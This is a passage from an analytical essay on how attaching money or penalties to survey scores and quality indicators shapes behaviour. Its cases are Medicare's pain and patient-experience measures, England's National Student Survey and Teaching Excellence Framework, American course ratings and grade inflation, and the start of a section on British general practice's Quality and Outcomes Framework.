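Clinicians' accounts fill part of that gap. HHS said that many clinicians reported pressure to overprescribe. Bateman, in *Heartland Daily News*, describes a study in *BMC Health Services Research* in which most clinicians surveyed believed that hospitals had contributed to the epidemic and named Medicare's pay-for-performance policy as the main driver. These reports are good evidence that clinicians felt pressure, since they know what their own hospitals reward, but poor evidence of how many prescriptions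 resulted. Clinicians who dislike being scored also have a reason to blame the scoring.

A better test would compare prescribing before and after November 2016 in hospitals inside and outside the payment programme. Prescribing had already peaked in the early 2010s, and states were tightening controls on it for their own reasons. After New York began requiring prescribers to check a monitoring database, for example, the number of patients getting opioids from several prescribers fell by 75% within a year. In a simple national before-and-after comparison, part of such declines would look like an effect of the survey change.

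CMS acted without waiting for such a test, and it lacked some of the data to run one. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes in its *Report to the Congress* (2019) that CMS tracked opioids in its outpatient drug benefit but had no similar programme for hospital care. Researchers know more about the effects of withdrawing payment from clinical indicators in British general practice, where doctors' records continued to show the care they gave.

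### Did payment improve patients' experience?

Tefera and Lehrman report that the share of patients who said their pain was always well controlled rose from 67% in the first published results, in March 2008, to 71% in those of December 2015. Other scores on the survey rose too. Most of these years also had public reporting, and four of them came before any money depended on the results, so the rise alone doesn't show what effect payment had.

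Researchers can separate the two because small rural "critical access" hospitals were exempt from the payment programme, but many took part in the survey voluntarily. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, found that patient experience did not improve significantly more in the hospitals facing the incentive than in the exempt ones. Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly, But No Evidence Medicare Incentives Promoted Meaningful Gains*. Small rural hospitals are an imperfect comparison for large urban ones, but both results are what one would expect from an incentive this small.

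Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) quotes a summary of a study that matched similar hospitals and compared changes in their scores. The study found that pain management was the only measure that improved in response to payment. The researchers warned that removing the pain measure might weaken the programme's effect on patient satisfaction.

This result has at least three possible explanations. Hospitals may have treated pain better, as CMS wanted. They may have found pain scores the easiest to raise because they could do it by prescribing more opioids, as the doctors feared. Or the result may be luck, since testing eight independent measures at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one false improvement about 18% of the time. Pain scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because better care and needless opioids could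 both raise them. Researchers would need to measure opioid prescribing in the same hospitals over the same period.

The small weight seems to have produced little improvement. It may also have caused little distortion, but this is less certain because hospitals could add their own incentives, and nobody measured those nationally. In the call-centre model, cutting the weight reduces real effort and gaming in proportion, so weak results on patient experience make large distortions from the federal payment itself less likely. They are much weaker evidence about doctors whose hospitals tied bonuses to the scores.

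Patient experience still makes up 25% of the total score, and 2% of basic fees still depends on that score. CMS rewrote parts of the survey for patients discharged from January 2025 but did not bring back the pain questions. While hospitals build up results on the new version, a 2024 rule bases the patient experience score for fiscal 2027 to 2029 on six unchanged dimensions. Each is worth 1/6 × 25% × 2%, or 0.083% of basic fees, about 50% more than pain management was worth in 2016.

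### A larger weight in Medicare Advantage

CMS has experimented more boldly with Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits in return for monthly payments. CMS gives each insurer's contract up to five stars for quality, based on a weighted average of several dozen measures rounded to the nearest half star. It normally raises the payment ceiling by 5% for contracts with four or more stars.

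Measures of patients' experience, complaints and access to care each carried a weight of 1.5 through the 2020 ratings, compared with 1 for a typical measure of whether patients received a recommended test. CMS raised the weight to 2 for the 2021 ratings and, in a June 2020 rule, to 4 for the 2023 ratings, saying it wanted to give patients' voices more emphasis. In April 2023 it set the weight back to 2 starting with the 2026 ratings, published in October 2025, saying this would bring the ratings into line with its other quality programmes and strike a better balance with clinical measures. Unlike the change to the pain questions, this cut was not a response to a scandal over distorted care.

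Suppose a contract averages 3 stars on ten of these measures and 4.3 stars on its other measures, which have a combined weight of 30. If each experience measure has a weight of 4, the overall score is 3.56, which rounds to 3.5 stars and earns no bonus. If the weight is 2, the same service gets a score of 3.78, which rounds to 4 stars and earns the bonus.

The four-star cutoff makes the pressure much harder to predict from the weight alone. A contract just below the cutoff has a strong reason to seek an extra tenth of a star on any measure where it can get one, while a contract far from the cutoff has almost none. Halving the weight therefore changed which insurers were near the cutoff and which measures were the easiest way over it, rather than halving the pressure on each insurer. Because every contract faced the new weights at once, it is also hard to tell whether the years at quadruple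 weight improved members' experience.

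## The National Student Survey in England's teaching ratings

English universities, like the insurers in Medicare Advantage, receive public ratings that depend partly on a survey and change abruptly at cut-offs. The survey is the National Student Survey (NSS), which final-year undergraduates across the UK have answered since 2005. Newspapers use the results in league tables, and universities use them to manage their departments. In 2017 the government began using them in the Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF), which rates universities and colleges gold, silver or bronze. Over the next nine years officials lowered the survey's weight, rewrote its questions, and then proposed much heavier penalties than any previously attached to it.

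### From answers to medals

According to the Department for Education's research report *Teaching Excellence and Student Outcomes Framework* (2017), assessors in the 2017 round began with six measures for each of the 231 universities and colleges with enough data. Three came from the NSS and covered teaching, assessment and feedback, and academic support. The other three were the dropout rate, the share of leavers in work or further study, and the share in highly skilled work or further study.

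Raw scores would have favoured universities whose students are easy to please or find jobs easily. Statisticians therefore compared each score with a benchmark, the sector average weighted to match the university's mix of students. A university earned a positive flag if it beat its benchmark by at least 2 percentage points and the gap was at least 1.96 standard deviations, which made it unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of at least 3 points and 3 standard deviations earned a double flag. Negative flags worked the same way for scores below the benchmark.

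If the benchmark for teaching is 84%, simple sampling arithmetic implies that a university with 2,000 respondents needs about 86% for a positive flag, while a college with 100 needs about 91%. A small college therefore had to score much higher or lower than its peers to be flagged.

Assessors then counted the flags. Universities with three or more positive flags and no negative ones initially received gold, those with two or more negative flags received bronze, and the rest received silver. Assessors could change this initial rating after reading the university's written case. The final ratings were 59 golds, 116 silvers and 56 bronzes.

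Benchmarks give some protection that the marketplace's star ratings lacked. If every university persuaded its students to rate it five points higher, the benchmarks would rise too and no university would gain a flag. But a university that refused to do this while the others did would fall behind.

### Halving the weight

While Parliament was debating the 2017 law behind the TEF, members complained that the TEF relied too much on the NSS. The government's policy response, *Teaching Excellence and Student Outcomes Framework* (October 2017), which has the same main title as the research report, lists the criticisms. One was that most students have attended only one university and can't compare it with another. Some critics thought the survey was biased against women and ethnic minorities. Others warned that universities could raise their scores by making courses easier.

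Defenders of the survey replied that universities wouldn't use it in their own planning if it were meaningless, and that it was a critical way to include students' views in the ratings. The TEF's chair and panel members said all three survey measures had been useful.

The government agreed with the defenders that the scores reflected real teaching quality, but halved the weight of each NSS measure, which cut the survey's share of the formula from a half to a third. The worry about the student voice was partly justified, because the other three measures record what students did, not what they thought of the teaching. But students also had a say as assessors, one for every two academics, and the government found no systematic difference between the two groups' judgements.

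Some students objected to this use of the survey, and several students' unions boycotted the 2017 NSS in protest at the TEF. At 12 universities and colleges, the response rate fell below the required 50%, and the government had to promise that no university would be disadvantaged by the boycott. Higher stakes led some students not to answer the survey, a different effect from the kinder answers they produced in the marketplace.

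To check the claim that courses were getting easier, the government also required universities to declare what share of their degrees were firsts or upper seconds one, two, three and ten years earlier. Assessors could treat a rise as evidence of falling rigour, but the figures were not part of the initial formula.

### Had the survey driven the awards?

The department's case for halving rested on two pieces of analysis, and one of them doesn't hold up.

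The sounder analysis used multiple correspondence analysis, a technique that finds which categories tend to occur together and summarises the patterns along a few dimensions. The three NSS measures accounted for 77% of the first dimension and 80% of the second, compared with the 50% expected if all six measures had contributed equally. Double positive flags on the three NSS measures made up 3 of the 30 categories but contributed 39% of the first dimension.

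This is good evidence that the NSS flags were the main thing separating universities. It is less direct evidence that the flags determined the awards, because the analysis built its dimensions without the awards. The department coloured the universities on the resulting map by award afterwards, and golds clustered near the positive survey flags. A model that predicted awards from flags would have tested the link more directly. The peer reviewer, Gavin Shaddick, approved the analysis but suggested that such a model could help to set the weights in future.

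The department also reported that the three survey measures had correlations of about 0.95 or more with one another, so each added little to the other two. But it calculated these correlations from the number of universities in each flag category, not from the flags individual universities received. Most universities had a neutral flag on any given measure, so the counts for almost any two measures are similar. The same method gives a correlation of 0.998 between teaching and graduate employment, higher than for any pair of survey measures.

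The report also includes a table of how many universities received each combination of flags for teaching and academic support. Of the 56 universities with a positive flag for academic support, 30 also had one for teaching and 26 were neutral on teaching. Scoring the flags from −2 to 2 gives a correlation of about 0.63 between the two measures. They overlap a good deal, but each provides information that the other lacks, so the claim that the survey's measures were nearly interchangeable is wrong. The survey's large share of the dimensions is still a reason to reduce its weight.

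### What the new weights changed

The department lowered the thresholds along with the weights. According to *Teaching Excellence Framework* (2017), its September summary of the decision, an initial gold now required at least three positive flags worth 2.5 in total and no negative ones. An initial bronze required at least two negative flags worth 1.5 in total. Each survey flag was worth 0.5 and each other flag 1. The table shows how many survey flags a university needed under the old and new rules.

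| Initial rating | Flags on the other three measures | Survey flags needed in 2017 | Survey flags needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | No positive flags | 3 | Not possible |
| Gold | One positive flag | 2 | 3 |
| Gold | Two positive flags | 1 | 1 |
| Bronze | No negative flags | 2 | 3 |
| Bronze | One negative flag | 1 | 1 |

Good survey results alone could no longer earn a university gold, but poor ones could still put it in bronze. If the department had halved the weights without changing the thresholds, three negative survey flags would have meant silver. It chose the new thresholds to keep results in line with those of 2017, which partly undid the effect of halving the weights.

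Halving the survey's weight also had a mixed effect on incentives. A university with one positive flag outside the survey had needed two survey flags for gold and now needed all three. If it already had two, it had more reason than before to pursue the third. As with the four-star cut-off in Medicare Advantage, the change did not halve the pressure on everyone.

The change's effect on actual awards is hard to determine. Only some universities applied in the 2018 and 2019 rounds, so the totals can't be compared with those of 2017. The department changed another rule at the same time, so that a measure with no flag counted as positive if its raw score was in the top 10% of the sector and negative if it was in the bottom 10%. This gave some universities a new way to earn gold, including through the survey.

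### Did the survey lower standards?

In September 2020, ministers went much further and claimed, in a policy paper on cutting bureaucracy, that the NSS had pushed down academic standards since it began. They repeated the concern that universities could get good scores by dumbing down courses, and asked the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, for a fundamental review of the survey.

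The OfS published the first part of its review in March 2021. Some academics told it that they had felt pressure to make their courses easier, but it found no firm evidence that the survey had lowered standards across the sector or caused grade inflation.

Broad trends also suggest that generous marking did not raise satisfaction. The share of students getting first-class degrees rose from about 16% to almost 30% during the 2010s, while overall satisfaction stayed at around 85%. League tables rewarded universities directly for awarding more firsts and upper seconds, so universities had a reason to mark generously even without the survey.

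These trends don't rule the claim out. Students may have come to expect higher marks, so a university might have had to mark more generously just to keep its score, and satisfaction would be flat in that case too. A better test would compare departments under different amounts of pressure over their NSS scores and check whether marks for similar work rose faster where the pressure was greater. The 2020 paper contained no such evidence, and the ministers' claim went well beyond what anyone had shown.

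### New questions and a new scale

In 2017, statisticians had already made the first major revision to the survey since 2005. Students had previously said whether they received "detailed" comments on their work, and now said whether the comments were "helpful". Helpfulness is closer to what a university should want, because a lecturer can make comments more detailed just by writing more. But the TEF combined three years of answers, so the statisticians had to adjust the benchmarks for the year in which students answered.

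The redesign that followed the OfS review was more thorough. Until 2022, students rated their agreement with statements such as "Staff are good at explaining things" on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. Since 2023, they have answered direct questions, such as how good staff are at explaining things, by choosing one of four answers, from "very good" to "not at all good". The OfS also dropped the overall satisfaction question in England, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept it.

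Direct questions avoid the problem that people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. In Garg and Johari's trial, clients were also much less likely to choose the top answer on a verbal scale than on a numeric one. But the old NSS scale was already verbal, so the gain from changing it was probably smaller.

In the first year, the share of positive answers rose on most themes, and the OfS warned against comparing the results with earlier years. At least part of the rise would have happened even if students' opinions had not changed. Suppose that 80% of students used to agree, 11% were neutral and 9% disagreed. If the neutral students split evenly once they had to choose a side, the positive share would rise to 85.5%.

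That could make the score slightly worse at telling universities apart, since there is less room above a benchmark of 85% than above one of 80%. The government had noticed the same problem in 2017, when universities with very high scores rarely earned a flag. But if neutral students lean one way at good universities and the other way at bad ones, forcing them to choose would make the differences between universities clearer. The average score doesn't show which effect is larger. To find out, analysts would have to compare the reliability of the old and new scores, as CMS did for its pain questions.

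Comparing England with the rest of the UK can't show what would have happened under the old design, because all four nations adopted the direct questions and the four-point scale in the same year. They differ on whether to ask about overall satisfaction. Dropping that question lowers the pressure a little, because league tables and university managers lose a single headline figure, but it doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate, and anyone can still average them.

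### The formula disappears

The halved weights applied in the 2018 and 2019 rounds. In the next round, in 2023, the OfS stopped counting flags. A panel judged each university on student experience and student outcomes, and the national data could make up no more than half of the evidence for either. The rest came from the university's written submission and, if its students provided one, a student submission. According to EdCentral, 51 of the 227 universities and colleges that took part received gold, 125 silver and 48 bronze. The other three had to improve before they could receive an award.

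Capping the data was arguably a better way to lower the pressure than halving the weights. A panel that sees a suspiciously good survey score next to a thin account of the teaching can discount the score, which wasn't possible under the 2017 formula until the second stage. The drawback is that ratings depend more on how well a university writes about itself, which may favour those that can afford a team to do it.

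The 2023 TEF round used survey results up to 2022, so no TEF rating has yet depended on the redesigned questions. The results from those questions so far come from a period when they affected league tables and reputations but not official awards.

### Higher stakes from 2027

Until then, the medals had mostly affected universities' reputations. The government had planned to let gold and silver universities raise their fees faster than bronze ones, but it never did. In June 2026 the OfS decided on a system with stronger consequences, starting in 2027–28. Each university will get separate ratings for student experience and student outcomes, with no overall rating. The experience rating will use an expanded set of NSS measures, according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*.

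The redesigned survey questions have outlasted the change of policy that followed them, while the halved weights lasted two rounds and disappeared with the formula in 2023. This is partly because a weight exists only in the rules of one exercise and ends when officials write new ones. The questions belong to a survey with many users, and changing them back would break the run of comparable results a second time. But the redesign's survival is weak evidence that it worked. The OfS kept the new questions and is raising the stakes attached to them.

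A bronze rating will now mean that a university meets only the minimum requirements. Times Higher Education's *OfS green-lights three-year student caps for TEF poor performers* (2026) reports that the regulator will limit growth in student numbers at universities rated bronze or "requires improvement". Bronze universities wait three years for their next assessment, so the limits could cover at least three recruitment rounds. The OfS argues that the limits give universities a strong reason to improve. McVitty, in *First round of consultation on future TEF sees movement*, adds that very low or rapidly falling NSS scores will count as a warning sign between assessments.

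The OfS published detailed proposals in October, with a consultation open until 28 January 2027. The Office for Students' *OfS seeks views on how the revised Teaching Excellence Framework would work* (2026) makes the medals optional. Universities that decline will receive a verdict of satisfactory or unsatisfactory instead. McVitty (2026), in *OfS begins second round of consultation on future TEF quality assessments*, sets out the consequences:

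| Result | Proposed effect on student numbers | Years until next assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | No limit | 5 |
| Silver | No limit | 4 |
| Bronze or satisfactory | No growth | 3 |
| Requires improvement or unsatisfactory | Cut of 10% a year | 2 |

Gold and silver universities could also gain access to higher tuition fees and some public funding, though much of this needs further consultation.

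Suppose a university has 10,000 students who each pay £9,500 a year. A 10% cut in student numbers would cost it £9.5 million a year in fees, and a second cut would leave it with 8,100 students. The survey would be only part of the evidence behind a cut, but the potential loss is much larger than the small share of fees that Medicare tied to its pain questions.

One October proposal, however, would loosen the penalties. In June the lower of a university's two ratings was to determine its penalties. Under the October plan, a university with bronze in one category and silver or gold in the other would face no limit on growth. Disappointing survey results could then lead to a bronze for student experience without restricting a university's growth, as long as it had silver or gold for outcomes. The OfS is also asking whether to apply the 10% cuts automatically or case by case.

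### Objections to relying on the data

About 220 organisations and individuals responded to the first consultation. Pye Tait Consulting's *Future approach to quality regulation* (2026), which analyses the responses, reports worries about gaps in the survey's coverage of students at further education colleges, erratic scores where student numbers are small, and data that lag behind events. The OfS dropped a plan to collect its own data from colleges outside the NSS, and around 100 of them will get no rating for student experience. Times Higher Education's *Revised TEF ‘unfairly penalises smaller institutions’* (2026) reports a complaint from Alex Proudfoot of Independent Higher Education, which represents many small providers, that this could put them on a par with poor performers through no fault of their own.

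GuildHE (2025), which represents smaller and specialist institutions, made a more basic objection. It argued that the NSS records students' opinions and is not a proxy for what they have learned, so the exercise risks "counting what it can measure". The OfS accepts that the survey records perceptions. According to Advance HE's summary, it responds that the scores are only part of the evidence, and that universities and students can point out in their submissions what the survey has missed.

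This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the data are incomplete, but a weaker one to the complaint that people can game them. A university has good reason to explain away a bad score, but no reason to explain why a good one is undeserved. Its students might do so in their own submission, but the proposals give them a reason not to. Wonkhe's *How (and why) to respond to OfS’ stage two TEF consultation* (2026) points out that evidence from students could now make cuts in a university's recruitment more likely. A student who reports poor teaching may therefore hurt her own department and the reputation of her degree. Employers in the online labour market faced a similar choice.

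Others worry that the penalties will do harm even if the ratings are accurate, because a university that can't grow has less money to spend on improving. In *OfS wants to intervene more strongly on quality*, Husbands and Kay (2026), who served as the TEF's chair and deputy chair, see a shift from helping universities improve towards checking that they comply. Supporters quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Toughened up’ TEF will ‘further fragment divided sector’* (2026) think that shift is necessary to deal with problems in franchising, where a university pays another college to teach its courses.

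The new penalties would at least make the rest of the UK a more useful comparison. The OfS regulates only England, so if the four nations keep the same questions, students in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will answer them without their universities risking an English growth limit. Analysts could compare how scores change in England and elsewhere after 2027. If English scores rose faster but drop-out rates and graduates' jobs did not improve similarly, that would suggest inflation like that in the marketplace.

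## Course ratings kept for teachers' own use

The National Student Survey covers whole degree programmes and reveals little about any one lecturer. Nearly all American universities ask students to rate each class and its teacher, usually at the end of term. The teaching centre at the University of Oregon says these ratings have a formative purpose, which is to show teachers what to improve, and a summative one, which is to help departments decide on raises, contract renewals, promotion and tenure (a permanent post). The centre points out that the summative purpose in particular rests on the assumption that ratings measure how well people teach.

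A teacher who knows that her department will see her ratings can raise them without teaching any better by giving higher grades to the students who rate her. Easier grading takes no extra work, and the department can't readily tell a generous B+ from an earned one. This is a form of gaming, like that in the call-centre example, and it also harms employers and graduate schools, who learn less from the grades.

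### What a limit on high grades did to ratings

Classes with higher average grades tend to give their teachers better ratings. This could be because generous grading raises ratings or because good teaching raises both. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, separated these explanations by studying a rule that lowered grades for reasons unrelated to any teacher's skill.

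Wellesley, a selective women's college outside Boston, decided that from autumn 2004 the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, or B+. The sciences, mathematics and economics were already below the limit, while most of the humanities and other social sciences were above it. Butcher and two colleagues, all economists teaching at the college, compared how grades and ratings changed in the two groups of departments.

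Relative to the departments already below the limit, grades in the others fell by 0.17 points, about a sixth of a letter grade. Teachers' ratings in those departments fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, from an average of 3.41. The share of students who "strongly recommended" their teacher fell by 5 percentage points from 61%, and the share who did not recommend the teacher rose from 5% to just over 7%.

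Dividing the change in ratings by the change in grades gives about 0.65 rating points per grade point. At that rate, a teacher who raised her class average from B to B+ would gain about 0.2 rating points, assuming the rate holds for larger changes.

The design is strong. Almost every student submitted a rating, because doing so gave them earlier access to their grades, so the fall in ratings can't reflect a change in who answered. Student ability in the two groups, as measured by entry test scores, did not shift either. But students may have disliked the rule itself as well as the lower grades, and enrolment in the affected departments fell by about 19% relative to the others.

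The study also shows only that easier grading raises ratings, not how many teachers had been grading easily for that reason. Humanities teachers had other reasons to grade generously. Butcher and colleagues suggest that a weak argument in an essay is harder to mark down than a wrong answer in mathematics, and that small departments need to attract students to survive.

A limit on grades is itself a remedy, because it blocks the easiest way to game the ratings while leaving them and their stakes alone. At Wellesley it mostly worked, although averages in the affected departments rose slightly above the limit from spring 2006. But the number of students majoring in those departments fell by about 30%, and black students' grades there fell by 0.36 points, twice the average drop. The larger drop may only mean that the old, compressed grades had hidden existing gaps.

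In 1996, Cornell University began publishing each course's median grade. Butcher and colleagues cite evidence that this sped up grade inflation because more students chose leniently graded courses.

### Three universities that narrowed the use of ratings

Ryerson University in Toronto, now called Toronto Metropolitan University, changed its rules on student evaluations of teaching because an arbitrator ordered it to. Farr's *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty* (2018) reports that the issue had come up in pay and conditions talks since 2003 and led to a formal grievance in 2009. In June 2018 the arbitrator, William Kaplan, ruled that the university must not use the results to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the university also had to replace the numerical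 scores with letters, remove question 15, present results as a frequency distribution (how many students chose each answer) together with the response rate, and train the people who evaluate teachers in the survey's biases.

Kaplan did not remove the ratings from tenure files. In the presentation *Limiting Use of Student Evaluations in Contracts*, Sakinofsky, a Ryerson management professor, quotes the principle that committees may use the results to learn about students' experience but not to draw conclusions about effectiveness. That distinction is hard for a committee to keep, because someone who reads that most students found a class confusing will probably think less of the teaching, even if the results are presented only as students' experience. The switch from numbers to letters discourages averaging, but anyone can convert the letters back.

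Michael Quick, provost of the University of Southern California, changed how the university used student ratings after reading research on bias in them. Higher Ed Dive reported that ratings would no longer be part of tenure and promotion review. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here’s How* (2019) describes a narrower ban. It reports that the university, after hearing from faculty, clarified that ratings could not be used as a primary measure. Peer review, in which colleagues examine a teacher's syllabus, assessments or classes, became the main method. Student ratings could still count as one sign of student engagement.

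USC left the details to its schools. *Teaching Evaluations Update* (Bar-Cohen, 2018), a message from the president of the faculty senate, includes answers from the provost's office, which admitted that "very little has been decided". For that year, the office recommended that schools start with teachers' written reflections on their own work.

Oregon's faculty senate first worried that students might punish teachers who enforced the rules against cheating, a concern similar to the one about grades. SERC's *University of Oregon* (2025), a case study of the reform, reports that a campus project then found lower ratings for women. The gap was fairly small but large enough to matter when departments ranked teachers by average score. In 2019 the senate voted to replace course evaluations with a "Student Experience Survey" by spring 2020. The senate's motion, *Phase out Current Student ‘Course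 Evaluations’*, bars the new survey from asking general questions about teaching quality and from serving as a standalone basis for merit, promotion or tenure.

| University | What ended | What took its place | Where student answers still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryerson, 2018 | Ratings as a measure of teaching effectiveness in promotion and tenure | Letters and frequency distributions | As evidence of students' experience |
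| USC, 2018 | Ratings as the primary measure | Peer review, on plans written by each school | As one sign of engagement |
| Oregon, 2019 | Averaged scores and general quality questions | Comments on specific elements of teaching | Alongside peer reviews and teachers' reflections |

None of the three made its end-of-term ratings purely formative. Oregon came closest by running a separate survey midway through each term and showing the results only to the teacher.

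### Does feedback without stakes improve teaching?

Researchers have tested this kind of mid-term feedback since the 1970s. Early reviewers disagreed about whether it worked, because many individual studies found no clear effect. Cohen's *Effectiveness of Student-Rating Feedback for Improving College Instruction* (1980) combined 22 comparisons from 17 studies. Each compared teachers who received their students' ratings partway through a course with teachers who did not. In 20 of them, researchers had assigned teachers to the two groups at random.

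Teachers who received feedback had higher ratings at the end of term in 20 of the 22 comparisons, although the difference was statistically significant in only 10. If feedback had no effect, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 16,500 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty because some comparisons came from the same study. On average, feedback raised ratings by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, over a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical teacher from the 50th to the 65th percentile.

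Teachers gained more when they also received help, such as a consultant who went through the results with them and suggested changes. Some estimates put ratings with consultation at up to four times as effective as ratings alone. If the ratio was four in Cohen's data, where 9 of the 22 comparisons included such help, teachers who only read their scores gained about 0.17 standard deviations, and those with help gained about 0.7. Most of the benefit therefore depends on paying someone to discuss the results, which adds to the cost of formative use.

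Later work supports consultation, but *Effectiveness of Consultation on Student Ratings Feedback* (2004), another meta-analysis, found little evidence about which consultation practices mattered most. *The impact of individual consultation on student ratings of teaching* compared ratings of the same courses one to three years before and after teachers saw a consultant, and found a lasting rise. This is weaker evidence than Cohen's, because teachers often seek help after an unusually bad year, and their ratings would have risen somewhat anyway.

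A more recent meta-analysis, *Can feedback from students to teachers improve different dimensions of teaching quality*, covers primary and secondary schools. The average effect across its 23 studies is 0.27 standard deviations and varies little between aspects of teaching. This is smaller than Cohen's effect, but schoolchildren are a different group of raters, so the difference doesn't show that feedback has become less useful in universities.

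Cohen's headline result uses student ratings both as the feedback and as the evidence that it worked. A teacher could use the feedback to explain things better or to become more agreeable, and either could raise her final rating. Butcher and colleagues cite a study that assigned students to classes at random and found that those who rated their teachers more highly tended to do worse in later courses. If that holds widely, some of the gain in ratings from feedback may have nothing to do with learning.

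Cohen's gain of 0.16 points is 4% of the range of a five-point scale, and Wellesley's 0.11 points are 3.7% of the range of a four-point scale. Grading a sixth of a letter more generously might therefore raise ratings about as much as a term of feedback does. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different colleges and decades, but a promotion committee would have no way to tell whether feedback or easier grading had caused a small rise in someone's ratings.

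### Changing the scale and the questions

Some faults in course ratings aren't caused by pressure. Students who underrate female teachers do it whether or not the scores affect anyone's job, so lowering the stakes reduces the damage from their bias but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik (2019) studied a large North American university that moved its teaching ratings from a ten-point to a six-point scale. In the most male-dominated fields, women had received lower ratings than men on the ten-point scale, and the gap largely disappeared on the six-point one. They also ran an experiment in which people rated the same lecture transcript, attributed to either a man or a woman, and the gap again depended on the scale. Their explanation is that raters associate a ten, but not a six, with brilliance, which they more readily attribute to men.

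The University of Oregon changed the questions in its course survey. According to its *About the Student Experience Survey*, students now mark each of ten elements, such as the organisation of the course or the clarity of its assignments, as beneficial, neutral or in need of improvement. In early pilots, which compared the same teachers on the same courses, the share of comments about the teacher as a person fell from 21% to 1.5%. This suggests that the earlier, general questions had prompted many of the personal remarks. It doesn't show whether the remaining comments are fair to women, which the university is still studying.

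USC also rewrote its questionnaire. Graddy and Clark (2018) told faculty in *New Learning Experience Evaluation Coming Spring 2018* that it covers five components of students' experience on a four-point scale and asks students how much they put into the course. USC aimed for a response rate of about 80% by having students fill it in during class, with the teacher out of the room and a student supervising.

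University of Oregon's *SES response rates* reports a response rate of 22% for lectures, compared with about 65% for the old ratings. The university stopped holding back the grades of students who didn't respond and added the mid-term survey at the same time, then had only one term before the pandemic. Response rates had also been falling since at least 2015.

The fall in responses hurt teachers more than it hurt evaluators. Under the old system, about 35 students in 100 wrote comments. Teachers saw all of them, but state law let evaluators see only signed comments, which came from 12 to 15 students. Now about 22 in 100 respond to the survey in lectures, and both teachers and evaluators see every comment. The reform was meant partly to provide better feedback, but teachers now receive fewer comments at the end of term, while evaluators receive slightly more.

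### Do ratings drift back into personnel decisions?

The University of Oregon has not fully removed course ratings from promotion decisions. Its *Materials for the Evaluation of Teaching* requires a report of survey results in the main file of every candidate for promotion, although reviewers may not rely on numerical summaries alone. Promotion now depends more on students' comments than on average ratings, but a teacher seeking it still has reason to keep students happy.

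The replacements for ratings also suffer from inflation. Some people at Oregon called the peer reviews "love letters" because colleagues rarely criticised one another. A professor reviewing a colleague faces much the same choice as an employer rating a freelancer, and may have to work with that colleague for decades. Since 2023 Oregon has encouraged reviewers to use a template with prompts for specific examples. This may make the reviews more informative, but it doesn't remove the reluctance to criticise.

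Administrators also want numbers they can compare. In 2024–25, a University of Kansas task force reviewed a survey that had already dropped questions likely to produce biased answers. Its *Student Survey of Teaching Task Force Final Report* found that low response rates had left departments judging teachers on small samples, and that some departments had written their own surveys. The task force's guiding principles still required some comparative, quantitative data on each teacher. At a 22% response rate, a class of 30 produces about seven responses, too few to tell most teachers apart.

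Other universities are at an earlier stage. Since 2013, California Polytechnic State University has asked all students whether the instructor and the course were "educationally effective". In June 2026 its Academic Senate adopted the *Resolution on Student Perceptions of Learning Experience*, which cites research finding that such questions are prone to bias and don't measure what they are meant to.

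The private ratings in the online labour market became public after less than two years because the platform needed them. Universities have a similar need, since they must decide whom to promote and students' answers are easier to collect than peer reviews. Even under a rule against using ratings alone, a committee can give them most of the weight when the other evidence is favourable for every candidate.

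If ratings encourage easy grading, grades should become somewhat tougher once ratings matter less. Oregon's follow-up covers response rates and comments, not grades. One test would compare how grades changed after the 2018 ruling at Ryerson and at Ontario universities that kept numerical ratings in tenure decisions. Only three regular terms passed before the pandemic disrupted grading everywhere, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Wellesley's stricter departments lost students, so departments might also keep grading generously to avoid the same loss, even if nobody reads their ratings.

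## Removing payment from quality indicators in British general practice

The universities that cut back their use of ratings collected little evidence on whether teaching improved or worsened afterwards. British general practice has much better records. The National Health Service (NHS) attached large payments to measures of family doctors' care in 2004, then withdrew some of the payments in England in 2014 and all of them in Scotland in 2016. Officials kept collecting data on the same care after the payments ended.

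General practitioners (GPs) mostly work in small practices that they own and that treat NHS patients under contract. By the late 1990s their pay had fallen well behind that of hospital specialists. According to *Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Roland and Guthrie, 2016), the government and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, privately agreed that GPs needed a large pay rise. In return, the BMA dropped its long-standing opposition to payment for quality. The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) began across the United Kingdom in April 2004 and could add about 25% to a practice's income, a far larger stake than Medicare placed on its pain questions.

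### Points, thresholds and exclusions

Practices earned points on more than a hundred indicators, such as the share of heart patients whose latest blood pressure reading was 150/90 or lower. By 2008–09 a practice could earn up to 1,000 points. Around 2011 each point cost the NHS about £1.1 million across England, or roughly £140 for an average practice.

A practice's points rose linearly with its score between a lower and an upper threshold. Suppose an indicator is worth 10 points, the thresholds are 40% and 90%, and a practice has 200 patients with the condition. At 65% it earns 5 points. Each further patient who meets the standard raises the score by half a percentage point and earns the practice 0.1 points, or about £14. The practice earns nothing more above 90%, so the upper threshold works like the call centre's bonus for everyone whose rating reaches 4.2.

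Doctors could also leave some patients out of the count, a practice the NHS calls exception reporting. They could exclude anyone who had ignored three invitations, refused treatment, was too frail for it or was already on the maximum dose. Without this rule, practices would have had a reason to press futile treatment on dying patients or remove uncooperative ones from their lists. The government worried that practices would abuse the rule to raise their scores. A practice with 70 of its 100 patients on target scores 70%, but if it excludes 10 of the others it scores 78%.

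Most practices used the rule sparingly. Guthrie and Tang (2016), in *What did we learn from 12 years of QOF?*, report that the median practice excluded 5.3% of patients, which raised practice income by a median of 2.8%. A few practices had suspiciously high exclusion rates, and the inspections that might have caught them were lax.

### Real gains and gaming

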